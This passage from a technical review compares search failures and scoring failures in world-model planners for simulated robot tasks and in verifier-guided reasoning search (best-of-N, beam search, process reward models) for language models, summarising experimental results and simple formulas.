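Uncertainty can be useful if the robot can resolve it by looking. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, trained a model to generate several possible futures and rewarded plans whose predicted futures differed. In simulated kitchens, a robot had to find the fridge. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the reward raised successes from one to five out of six. When the fridge was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. The samples are small, but the results may explain why rewarding disagreement failed in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their robots could already see nearly everything relevant, so an uncertain plan offered little new information.

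Disagreement among the members is most reliable as a warning when the model could represent the task correctly but lacks data, and when its input shows that the situation is unfamiliar. Abbas and colleagues' large networks met both conditions outside their training range. The courtyard map fails the first condition, and the predictors on the slippery floor fail the second. Short predictions also help, because the members have less time to converge on the same wrong prediction.

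Even an accurate warning that the model is wrong improves the decision only if the planner has a better alternative. The penalty in EfficientTDMPC helped on tasks that end when a robot falls, where an overrated plan can be especially damaging. In TwoRoom's missing corner, the planner had no familiar route to choose instead.

Wang recommends testing a signal on recorded outcomes before using it as a penalty. One measure is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen bad case than for a good one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wang would reject any signal that scores below 0.65, which would rule out disagreement in the obstacle arena, where it scored 0.60.

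A measure can pass such a test in familiar conditions and still fail when conditions change. On Push-T, disagreement scored 0.80 at identifying the worst quarter of one-step errors, but it still fell when the floor became slippery. The test would reveal this only if it included slippery floors, and a designer cannot collect examples of every change a robot might encounter.

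## When a plan fails, is the search or the model at fault?

Before it acts, a planner often can't reliably tell whether its model is wrong. After a plan fails, researchers can look for the cause by comparing it with a plan that works. If the planner never evaluated a working plan that its model would have scored higher, it needs more evaluations or better candidates. If the model scored the failed plan above the working one, more evaluations may only find more plans that the model scores too highly.

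### The known-solution test

Jia and colleagues call the first case a search failure and the second a scoring failure. Their test needs a task that the planner failed and a plan known to solve it. They score the known solution with the planner's own model and compare the result with the scores of the plans the planner tried:

- If the known solution scores better than all of them, the search failed. The planner would have chosen this plan if it had tried it.
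- If any plan the planner tried scores at least as well, the scoring failed.

Suppose the hospital robot has to deliver its parcel within 11 minutes, and only the corridor is fast enough. If the robot takes the basement, the test classifies this as a scoring failure, because the map gives 7 minutes for the basement and 10 for the corridor, so evaluating the corridor would not have changed the robot's choice. If the robot evaluates only the courtyard and goes that way, the test classifies this as a search failure, because the map gives 12 minutes for the courtyard, so the robot would have chosen the corridor if it had evaluated it.

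In a scoring failure, the model scores a failed plan at least as high as a known solution. By the earlier bound on the regret of a single decision, the model's errors on the two plans must then differ by at least as much as the plans' true values do.

A search failure doesn't show that a larger search would find a working plan, because the model ranked one good plan correctly but may misjudge others. In a scoring failure, the planner may also have missed some other plan that the model would have ranked first. The result could also depend on which known solution the researchers use, although switching to other working plans changed none of 20 results on Push-T and one of 50 on Metaworld.

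### Which tasks fail by search and which by scoring

Jia and colleagues built most of their tasks from recorded demonstrations. They gave the planner the start of a short recording and an image of its end, and used the recorded actions as the known solution. For Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal, they wrote a path by hand. They tested three models, all with CEM as the planner: DINO-WM, the robot version of V-JEPA 2, and JEPA-WM, which shares DINO-WM's image encoder but has a different predictor.

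| Task | Model | CEM's failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2 | 10 of 90 | 0 |

The RoboCasa result is the weakest, because a robot that stands still solves 69 of the 90 tasks.

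To check the test, the researchers took 64 further Push-T tasks and, for each one, executed 900 of the 9,000 plans that CEM had tried. CEM failed 20 of these tasks. In 17 of the 20, the known solution scored better than all 900 plans, and none of those plans worked. In the other three, the test found a scoring failure, and at least one of the 900 plans worked.

On Metaworld, the fault could lie in the model's prediction of the final image or in the way the planner compares that image with the goal. Jia and colleagues separated the two by executing plans and applying the same comparison to the real final images. For both predicted and real images, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that the comparison gives a random success a lower cost than a random failure. It was 0.94 for real images but 0.54 for predicted ones, where 0.5 is chance, so the fault lay in the predictions rather than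 the comparison.

When one plan for a task worked and another failed, costs computed from real images ranked the working plan higher 98% of the time, but costs computed from the model's predictions did so only 25% of the time. The predictions can do worse than chance because CEM selects the plans with the lowest predicted cost, and the model underestimates the cost of many of them. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open a door, at a cost of 0.79, and ranked it above the known solution, which had a predicted cost of 1.00. CEM's plan opened the door only partway, and its real cost was 1.67.

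### Searching more

Jia and colleagues ran CEM with four times as many plans per round. Beforehand, they predicted that a lower cost under the model would tend to mean a lower real cost on Push-T, but not on Metaworld.

| Task and model | Rank correlation between the changes in predicted and real cost | Successes, normal search | Successes, fourfold search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0.51 | 62 of 96 | 70 |
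| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 68 of 96 | 70 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | −0.10 | 45 of 112 | 43 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 27 of 112 | 34 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with either model, but lowered the real cost on fewer than half. The contrast between the two environments is clear for DINO-WM, but for JEPA-WM it could be chance, and so could the rise from 27 to 34 successes.

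Even on Push-T, the larger search repaired search failures at about the same rate as scoring failures (16 of 52 and 3 of 10). Better candidates helped more with the search failures. Adding 100 recorded action sequences to CEM's final candidates repaired 30 of them and none of the scoring failures, with only 1% more evaluations.

A smaller search did not prevent scoring failures either. On 28 other Metaworld tasks, cutting the search from 4,500 plans to 450 reduced DINO-WM's successes from 13 to 9, and all 19 failures were still scoring failures. A few hundred evaluations were enough to find a plan that the model wrongly ranked above a working one.

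Jia and colleagues also came close to testing planning with only a handful of model evaluations. They drew random subsets of plans that they had already executed and, from each subset, picked the plan that DINO-WM scored best. The Push-T plans came from CEM and the Metaworld plans from demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Plans to choose from | Push-T, model's choice | Push-T, at least one works | Metaworld, model's choice | Metaworld, lowest real cost | Metaworld, at least one works |
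|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 65 | 67 | 54 | 68 | 77 |
| All (900 or 30) | 69 | 73 | 50 | 80 | 95 |

On Push-T, the model found nearly every working plan in the subset. On Metaworld, choosing among five plans was better than taking one at random, but choosing among 30 lost nearly half of that gain. Results varied widely between tasks. In the third of tasks where the model ranked plans best, success rose from 47% with one plan to 61% with five and 63% with 30. In the third where it ranked them worst, success was 42% with either one plan or five, and fell to 32% with 30. A small budget therefore limited both the harm from a bad model and the benefit from a good one.

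### When the final score stops mattering

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a search of 320 scored plans with the usual 9,000. They executed every plan in CEM's last round and recorded whether any worked, whether the best-scored one worked, and how often a random one worked. They used Push-T, Wall and PointMaze, in which the agent moves a ball through a maze. The table gives percentages of 144 episodes for JEPA-WM, and the results for DINO-WM were similar.

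| Task | Scored plans | At least one final plan works | Best-scored plan works | Random final plan works | Success, planning once | Success, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 90 | 56 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 92 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 91 |
| Push-T | 320 | 26 | 18 | 2 | 13 | 36 |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 69 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Wall | 320 | 36 | 30 | 4 | 27 | 55 |
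| Wall | 9,000 | 84 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 88 |

After the small search, the best-scored plan was far more likely to work than a random one. On Push-T and Wall, most searches found no working plan. On PointMaze, nearly all searches found one, but the model often gave a better score to a plan that failed.

After the large search, the model's scores no longer helped to pick among CEM's final plans, and the best-scored plan was no better than one chosen at random. The scores had guided CEM to those plans, so this doesn't show that scoring was useless. On Push-T, the final plans had become so similar that they all worked or all failed in 130 of the 144 episodes. On PointMaze, some worked and others failed in 82 episodes, and in those episodes the best-scored plan worked 72% of the time and a random one 74%.

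Zhang and Li also scored the small search's final plans by their real final images instead of the predicted ones. They measured the regret of the best-scored plan, where 0 is the best available plan and 1 is a random choice. On PointMaze, using real images lowered regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so the predictions were the main problem. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even perfect predictions would not have helped much, because the distance between images was a poor guide to which of these plans was best.

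Improving the scores in a way that helps the planner is hard. Zhang and Li trained two new scoring functions that ranked fixed sets of plans better than the original, but neither raised the success rate. On RoboCasa, a new cost function from Jia and colleagues raised DINO-WM's AUROC on recorded plans from 0.55 to 0.77, but CEM solved 74 tasks with it instead of 75, because it found other plans that the new function overrated. Training the model further on demonstrations from the same kitchen did help, raising successes from 75 to 82 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA 2.

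### What replanning repairs

Replanning raised success in every comparison that Zhang and Li made, but by very different amounts. On PointMaze, replanning six times with 320 plans each (1,920 evaluations) succeeded in 90% of episodes, while a single search with 9,000 evaluations succeeded in 77%. On Push-T, the large single search did better, succeeding in 67% of episodes against 36% for replanning. A single search also did better in a separate Push-T run where both methods used the same total number of evaluations, solving 70 of 144 episodes against 52 for replanning.

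Yin and colleagues found a similar difference when they counted failures after each round of planning. The standard planner failed in 179 of 600 navigation episodes after one round, but in only 33 after three. On Push-T with DDP-WM, another model built on DINO-WM's encoder, failures fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

These differences fit Zhang and Li's test with real images. A new observation corrects a wrong prediction, which was the main problem on PointMaze, but not a poor measure of distance or a search that keeps missing good pushes. The success rate with replanning can therefore be high even when the model often leads to the wrong plan.

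### Better candidates with the same model

Yin and colleagues use a broader definition of search error. They blame the search for any failure that another planner could avoid with the same model, the same cost function and the same number of evaluations. No one knows how well the best such planner would do, but any better planner gives a lower bound:

search error ≥ failure rate of the standard planner − failure rate of the better planner.

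The better planner changes only how CEM samples actions. DINO-WM and similar models predict the effect of five actions at a time, and in the Push-T training data those five actions are usually similar. Standard CEM draws each one independently, so they partly cancel out. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, while in the training data it is 0.89. The better planner draws one action and repeats it five times, which makes large movements about eight times as likely in the first round.

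Over 1,188 episodes with DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WM, the new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. The share was 34% on Push-T and 74% on the two navigation tasks. On Wall, the new planner eliminated 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing DINO-WM's predictor with DDP-WM's eliminated only two. The gain on DDP-WM disappeared when the new planner started with the old, smaller movements.

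CEM executes the average of its best plans. With a planner that executes the single best-scored plan instead, the same change reduced successes on Push-T from 52 to 34 out of 96. In the 24 episodes that the researchers examined closely, 35% of this planner's five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM. Its typical real cost was four times the predicted cost. Averaging the best plans kept CEM within the range where its model was accurate.

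Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, removed prediction errors by replacing a learned predictor with the simulator, while keeping the same image encoder, cost function and CEM budget. Success on OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, rose from 66.2% to 76.8%, which eliminated about a third of the failures. On Two-Room, a navigation task, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5%.

In 86 of the 87 remaining failures on Two-Room, and 127 of the 139 on OGBench-Cube, none of the logged plans reached the goal. Even with a perfect model, a planner can't select a plan that the search never proposes. If one random plan in 10,000 works, 300 independent draws include a working plan only 3% of the time, and 16 draws 0.16%.

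Starting CEM from a similar recorded demonstration helped more than perfect predictions did. With the learned predictor, this starting point raised success to 98.2% on Two-Room and 88.3% on OGBench-Cube. On Reacher it lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%, so a poor starting point can also lead the search to worse plans.

Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to search, but their test does not fully rule out the cost function as a cause. CEM moves towards plans with low costs, so a misleading cost function could have led it away from the goal. They report that when working plans were present, the cost function nearly always ranked one first, but about 93% to 95% of the plans in those cases worked, so a random choice would have done almost as well. They could have settled whether the cost function was at fault by using it to score a known solution.

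### Leaving the model out

When the scoring is at fault, a planner can use demonstrations without using the model to choose among them. Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end positions best matched the robot's current position and its goal, and executed their average.

A simplified case shows when this should work. Suppose each recorded plan differs from a working plan by a shared offset b plus an individual deviation with variance s², and the cost is the squared distance from the working plan. The expected cost is then

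b² + s² for a random plan, and b² + s²/K for the average of K plans.

With b = 1, s = 3 and K = 30, these are 10 and 1.3. Averaging removes the individual deviations but not the shared offset. Using an accurate model to choose a plan could do better than averaging, by finding one whose deviation happens to cancel the offset, but using a very inaccurate model is no better than choosing at random.

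On 168 new Metaworld tasks, the average of the 30 sequences solved 127. Using the model to choose one of them solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, no more than the 93 solved by the closest-matching sequence. Starting CEM from the 30 sequences solved 92 and 89, respectively. The sequences were good enough, since at least one of them worked in 159 tasks.

Much of this advantage came from using the hand's goal position in retrieval. Without it, the average solved only 13 tasks. Success required both the object and the hand to be in the right place. When only the object's position counted, the average still did clearly better, succeeding 138 times, compared with 108 and 107 for the model's choice. The average's lead over CEM initialized with the task's own demonstrations was small enough to be chance. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations solved 128 tasks, so averaging was not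 essential.

On tasks where the search was at fault, following the average of the demonstrations without the model worked worse than planning with it. The average solved 44 of 96 Push-T tasks, while CEM started from demonstrations solved 80 with DINO-WM and 79 with JEPA-WM. On Wall, the average solved 3 of 64 tasks and CEM solved 59. The recorded paths pass through the door at different times, so their average tends to miss it.

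### Making the model worse on purpose

Push-T and Metaworld differ in many ways besides model accuracy, so Jia and colleagues kept Push-T, the planner and the demonstrations fixed and damaged only the model's predictor, by rounding its weights to 6, 5, 4 and 3 bits. At 3 bits, the weights in each row can take at most eight different values. The table covers 96 new episodes at each precision. "CEM from demonstrations" uses the model throughout, while the average does not use it.

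| Precision | DINO-WM, scoring failures of plain CEM | DINO-WM, CEM from demonstrations | JEPA-WM, scoring failures of plain CEM | JEPA-WM, CEM from demonstrations | Average, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 of 41 | 86 | 4 of 39 | 85 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 37 of 62 | 57 | 5 of 37 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 53 of 72 | 44 | 9 of 44 | 86 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 82 of 88 | 6 | 41 of 63 | 67 | 53 |
| 3 bits | not run | 0 | not run | 1 | 53 |

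As the predictor got worse, search failures turned into scoring failures. Good starting plans did not protect CEM, because it moved away from them towards plans that the damaged model scored too highly. The average stayed at 53 because nothing it depends on had changed.

It is uncertain at what precision the model became a liability. For DINO-WM, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance at 6 and 5 bits, and the average was reliably better only at 4 and 3. JEPA-WM tolerated more rounding because it kept the plans in nearly the right order. It typically ranked only one of 100 recorded sequences above the known solution at 4 bits, but 59 at 3 bits. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a model is for planning.

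Part of the collapse came from the strict definition of success, which requires both the block and the pusher to end in the right place. At 4 bits, CEM with DINO-WM still placed the block correctly in 51 episodes, compared with 60 for the average, but the pusher was usually out of position. At 3 bits, it placed the block correctly in only 11.

Jia and colleagues fixed a rule for choosing between the two methods before they ran the new episodes. The rule uses the average if the share of practice tasks that CEM fails because of scoring is at least as large as the share that the average fails. Across all ten settings, the rule solved 678 of 960 episodes, while always averaging solved 530 and always using CEM solved 517. Comparing the success rates of plain CEM and the average on the practice tasks would have led to the same choices, so the known-solution test was not needed to choose the better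 method, though it does explain why that method is better.

This is the most direct evidence here on how planning deteriorates as a model gets worse, but it covers one task and one artificial kind of model error, rounding, which changes predictions everywhere, whereas a slippery floor or a locked door changes particular outcomes. None of these four studies tested whether an ensemble or a penalty for disagreement would have delayed the collapse.

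### Why the studies assign blame differently

The hospital robot's trip through the basement is a scoring failure in the known-solution test, because the basement scores better than the corridor on the robot's map. It could be a search error under Yin and colleagues' definition, because a planner with the same map would have taken the corridor if it had never considered the basement. Their 55% therefore includes some failures that Jia and colleagues would blame on the model. The failure would disappear in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because a perfect map would show the basement trip taking 20 minutes.

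This accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. On Push-T, Jia and colleagues blame the search for 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28, while Yin and colleagues blame it for at least 34%. The 34% is a minimum that depends on the one alternative planner they tried. Jia and colleagues tried an improved version of CEM with the same number of evaluations, which led to 9 fewer failures for DINO-WM and 10 fewer for JEPA-WM. By Yin and colleagues' method, that gives similar minimums of 26% and 36%. Zhang and Li also found that when the planner failed after a large search on Push-T, it was usually because none of its final plans worked.

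On PointMaze, Zhang and Li attribute many failures after a small search to the ranking of plans, while Yin and colleagues removed 17 of 22 failures with a new planner. But Yin and colleagues let the planner replan, which corrects many bad choices. They also count choosing an overrated plan as a search error if it could have been avoided.

The results on Metaworld differ for another reason, the distance to the goal. Zhang and Li used goals too far away for any of CEM's plans to reach, so the plans could only be compared by partial progress. They found that even real final images were a poor guide to which of CEM's final plans was best, with a regret of 0.83. Jia and colleagues used only goals that a single plan could reach, and found real final images very informative.

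### What the tests require

The known-solution test needs a working plan for every failed task, so a robot can't use it on a task that nobody has solved. Executing hundreds of candidates also requires returning to the same starting state each time, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere. Yin and colleagues' method needs only a second planner, but it can never show that a failure was the model's fault, because an even better planner might have avoided the failure.

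All four studies used simulated tasks and a few visual models, most of which share one image encoder. Developers could run the tests on practice tasks before deploying a planner, but the main cause of failure can change with the task. When Jia and colleagues moved the Push-T goal twice as far away, DINO-WM's scoring failures rose from 3 of 20 to 13 of 25, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures.

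## Do the corrections work when a learned verifier scores a language model's reasoning?

A language model can solve a maths problem by writing several solutions and submitting the one with the best score. A verifier, usually a second neural network, assigns the scores without access to the correct answer. Scoring one solution or reasoning step is one model evaluation. The score is the predicted value, and the correctness of the answer is the true value.

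An outcome reward model scores complete solutions. A process reward model also scores partial ones, by estimating whether they will lead to a correct answer. Best-of-N draws N complete solutions and submits the one with the highest score. Beam search, a simple form of tree search, builds solutions step by step and, after each step, keeps only the few partial solutions with the highest scores.

Scoring a reasoning step can take much less time than writing one. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, measured 571 milliseconds to write a step and 32 to score it, so writing one step takes about as long as scoring 18. When the verifier is a large language model, one verdict may take as long as writing a new answer.

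### How accurate a verifier tree search needs

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, simulated verifiers of different accuracies by randomly inverting a chosen share of the correct scores for programs. The programs were database queries and solutions to school maths problems. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than reranking (best-of-N). At 90%, tree search began to do better, but it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

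Real verifiers did not produce this gain. On Spider, a standard set of database questions, GPT-3.5 distinguished correct queries from wrong ones 90% of the time when given the results of running them. With this verifier, tree search solved 66% of the questions and reranking solved 67%. With a perfect verifier, tree search solved 76% and reranking 71%. A possible reason is that a search keeps producing new queries and favours those the verifier overrates, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set.

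They also examined questions that reranking solved and tree search missed, using their best query verifier. In 17 of 28 cases on Spider, and 12 of 24 on a harder set, the verifier had scored a wrong query above a correct one. These were scoring failures and the rest were search failures, so both kinds were common, as in the robot tasks.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared search methods on 23 collections of maths problems, using a verifier trained to score reasoning steps. Best-of-8 solved 72.7% of problems, beam search 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so for about 7% of problems the verifier's top-scored solution was wrong even though a correct one was available. The correlation between the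 verifier's scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was lower for kinds of problems that were not in the training data.

With larger verifiers, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found step-by-step search slightly better than best-of-8. Song and colleagues found similar results with two of the three verifiers they tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. On average across five small language models, beam search solved about 3 percentage points more of the problems than best-of-N with those two verifiers. With the third, Math-Shepherd, beam search solved 57.4% and best-of-N 61.4%.

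*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses why tree search needs such a good verifier. A beam search cannot recover once it has discarded every partial solution that could still lead to the correct answer. If this happens with probability 5% at each step, 40% of searches have failed after ten steps. Drawing more candidates per step raises the chance that one of them can still lead to the correct answer, but also the chance that a wrong one gets a very high score.

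### Drawing more answers

Most studies of best-of-N assumed an accurate verifier, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, instead derives the success rate for a verifier that makes mistakes. (This is Srinivasan Iyengar, not the Iyengar of robust dynamic programming.) Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The system submits a random accepted answer, or none if the verifier rejects them all. With s = tp + f(1 − p), the chance of submitting a correct answer after drawing N is

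(tp/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. More answers raise only the second factor, so the chance of success cannot exceed tp/s. The table applies the formula to an easy and a hard problem, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Answers drawn | Easy problem (p = 20%), at least one correct | Easy problem, submitted answer correct | Hard problem (p = 3%), at least one correct | Hard problem, submitted answer correct |
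|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 11% | 9% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 39% | 19% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 86% | 22% |

As the number of answers grows from a handful to many, the main limit shifts from how often the language model is right to how often the verifier is wrong.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, varied verifier error by randomly flipping a chosen share of a perfect verifier's verdicts. The verdicts were on answers from a small language model, which wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions.

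| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Random answer | 20.9% |

A 10% error rate does so much damage because wrong answers usually outnumber correct ones. If one of the 32 answers is correct, the verifier accepts about three wrong ones on average, and an accepted answer picked at random is correct about 27% of the time.

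The same errors did much less harm when Hou used the verifier to train the language model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection kept 57% of the possible gain, while two training runs kept 91% and 106%. Random errors can make a single choice wrong, but they average out over thousands of training examples. The format checker's error is systematic, and training with it kept only 30% and 16% of the gain.

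In Hou's experiment, the majority vote did better than the verifier that erred 30% of the time and worse than the one that erred 10% of the time. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) derives how strong a verifier's evidence must be to justify overruling a majority vote. It measures strength by how many times more likely a verdict is for a correct answer than for a wrong one. For an acceptance, this ratio is 9 when 10% of verdicts are flipped and 2.3 when 30% are.

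Wrong answers also make up a larger share of accepted answers when the language model is rarely right, which is when the verifier matters most. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. Then 2% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right half the time, but two-thirds are wrong if it is right 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed this pattern by having human experts check accepted answers. They found more wrong ones when the model had needed more attempts to get an answer accepted.

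A verifier can be worse at rejecting wrong answers when they come from a better language model. In Iyengar's data on programming tasks, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by an early model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Similarly, MuZero's model was often inaccurate about policies better than the one it had learned from.

### When more answers lower accuracy

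In Iyengar's formula, success levels off but never falls. It can fall when the system submits the answer with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this happens when scores are normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

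N = exp[ (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) ],

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of wrong answers. With means of 1 and 0 and σ₁ = 1, this is about 7 answers if σ₀ is 1.5 and about 3,000 if σ₀ is 1.25. The approximation is rough for such small numbers as 7.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. DINO-WM had the same problem on Metaworld, where choosing among 30 plans worked worse than choosing among five.

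The proposed remedy is to stop drawing answers at the point where more would start to lower accuracy. To estimate that point, the method fits two bell curves to the scores after each new answer and treats the curve with the higher scores as the correct answers. This raised accuracy only on datasets where extra answers did harm. The method always draws at least 32 answers, so it can't help with smaller budgets.

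### Asking several judges

Iyengar also used verdicts from eight language-model judges to test whether more calls to a judge help. Each call went to a random judge, and the majority verdict determined whether an answer was accepted. More calls raise the limit on success only if they increase acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones.

On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers by 3% and of wrong answers by 5%. The success rate changed by at most 0.3 points. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting could not remove these errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter and acceptance of correct answers rose by 7%. Nine calls raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with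 64.

These gains don't account for the compute that the verifier calls use. When one call took as much compute as generating one new answer, always making nine calls was on average 3.8 points worse on GPQA than the best split of the budget between calls and new answers, and always making one call was 2.6 points worse. On MATH-500, one call was nearly optimal. This agrees with the earlier calculation for ensembles, in which extra members were worth the compute only if the members' errors were large and mostly independent.

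### Cautious selection

A strict verifier can make results worse when there are few candidates. Iyengar examined a software agent's attempts to fix reported bugs. With one attempt per bug, requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no other attempt to fall back on. Iyengar's planner, which learns from a small set of labelled examples, used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

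Theory gives some support for caution when using more candidates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-N can be suboptimal and proposes a pessimistic alternative with an optimality guarantee. According to Yano and colleagues' review, Hsu and colleagues found in 2026 that pessimism is necessary when extreme scores are common, while optimism works when they are rare.

Joo and Klabjan apply worst-case planning to beam search. They assume that the verifier makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, and keep the set with the best worst-case total score. This total is

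sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities over all pairs),

where B limits the size of the errors. The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each solution's similarity to itself, which is 1. Suppose three partial solutions score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, the first two are nearly identical, and the third is unrelated to them. With B = 0.2, keeping the first two gives 1.78 − 0.40 = 1.38, while keeping the first and third gives 1.70 − 0.28 = 1.42. The search therefore keeps the third in case the verifier overrates the other two.

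This method improved verifier-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat competing methods in 14 of 16 settings. But it can't correct the choice of a single answer, because every candidate then gets the same penalty, B, and the method still picks the one with the highest score.

### Rescoring uncertain steps

Song and colleagues' method, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search (UATS), divides its budget between checking scores and writing new steps. At each stage it does the following:

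1. Score every partial solution seven times, each time with randomly chosen parts of the verifier switched off, and calculate the mean and spread.
2. Select uncertain solutions for rescoring. A solution qualifies if its spread is above a threshold and its mean plus a bonus comes within 0.04 of the best mean among the others.
3. Divide a budget of extra scores among the selected solutions, favouring those that look best.
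4. Divide the new steps among all the partial solutions according to their updated means.

In the basic version these settings are fixed. In the adaptive version, a small network trained on maths problems adjusts them during the search.

UATS does not lower the scores of uncertain solutions. In one example from the paper, a wrong step had a mean score of 0.85 and a correct one 0.76, but the wrong step's score varied far more. If rescoring left both means unchanged, the wrong step would still get about 1.6 times as many continuations as the correct one. Rescoring reduces only the sampling noise from switching off parts of the verifier, not the verifier's systematic error. The paper's proof that UATS limits the damage from errors assumes that the scores are right on average.

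Even so, UATS did well in the experiments. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved, averaged over the five language models and budgets from 4 to 256 candidate solutions. DORA, the strongest competing method on average, spreads its budget over different lines of reasoning.

| Verifier | DORA | UATS, fixed settings | UATS, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 61.7 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
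| Skywork | 72.2 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72.5 | 73.7 | 75.6 |

The paper states that adaptive UATS led DORA by 4.9 points on average, but its detailed results show an average lead of 3.6 points. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the lead was 3.8 points, or about one more problem solved.

The gain was largest with Math-Shepherd, the verifier that gave the worst results. With this verifier and one language model, removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed version lowered performance by 6.8 points. But the version without the estimates scored each solution only once, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of knowing the spread of several scores from that of averaging them.

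Adaptive UATS beat every competitor with all 15 pairs of language model and verifier, whereas no single disagreement penalty helped on all four of Zhang and colleagues' control tasks. One explanation is that UATS uses uncertainty to decide what to check, so it does not steer away from unfamiliar solutions that may be correct. The 15 pairs are also more alike than the control tasks, since all of them solve maths problems.

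### Planning for random outcomes

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which the same action can have different results. Its example is a choice between a stock that always earns 0.9 and one that earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. RAP, an earlier tree search, samples the outcome from a language model several times and keeps the most frequent answer, so it values the second stock at 1 and chooses it. PlanU records the whole distribution of returns for each action, so it values the second stock at its average return of 0.6 and chooses the first. It also gives a bonus to actions in unfamiliar situations.

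One test of PlanU used block-stacking tasks in which each action failed 20% of the time. On tasks that needed at least six moves, with the language model Mistral-7B, RAP succeeded 17% of the time, a version of RAP with Epistemic MCTS 34%, and PlanU 56%. With a model based on DeepSeek-R1, PlanU's lead over Epistemic MCTS was less than 1 percentage point. On 45 travel-planning tasks with random delays, PlanU completed 38% and the next best method completed 23%.

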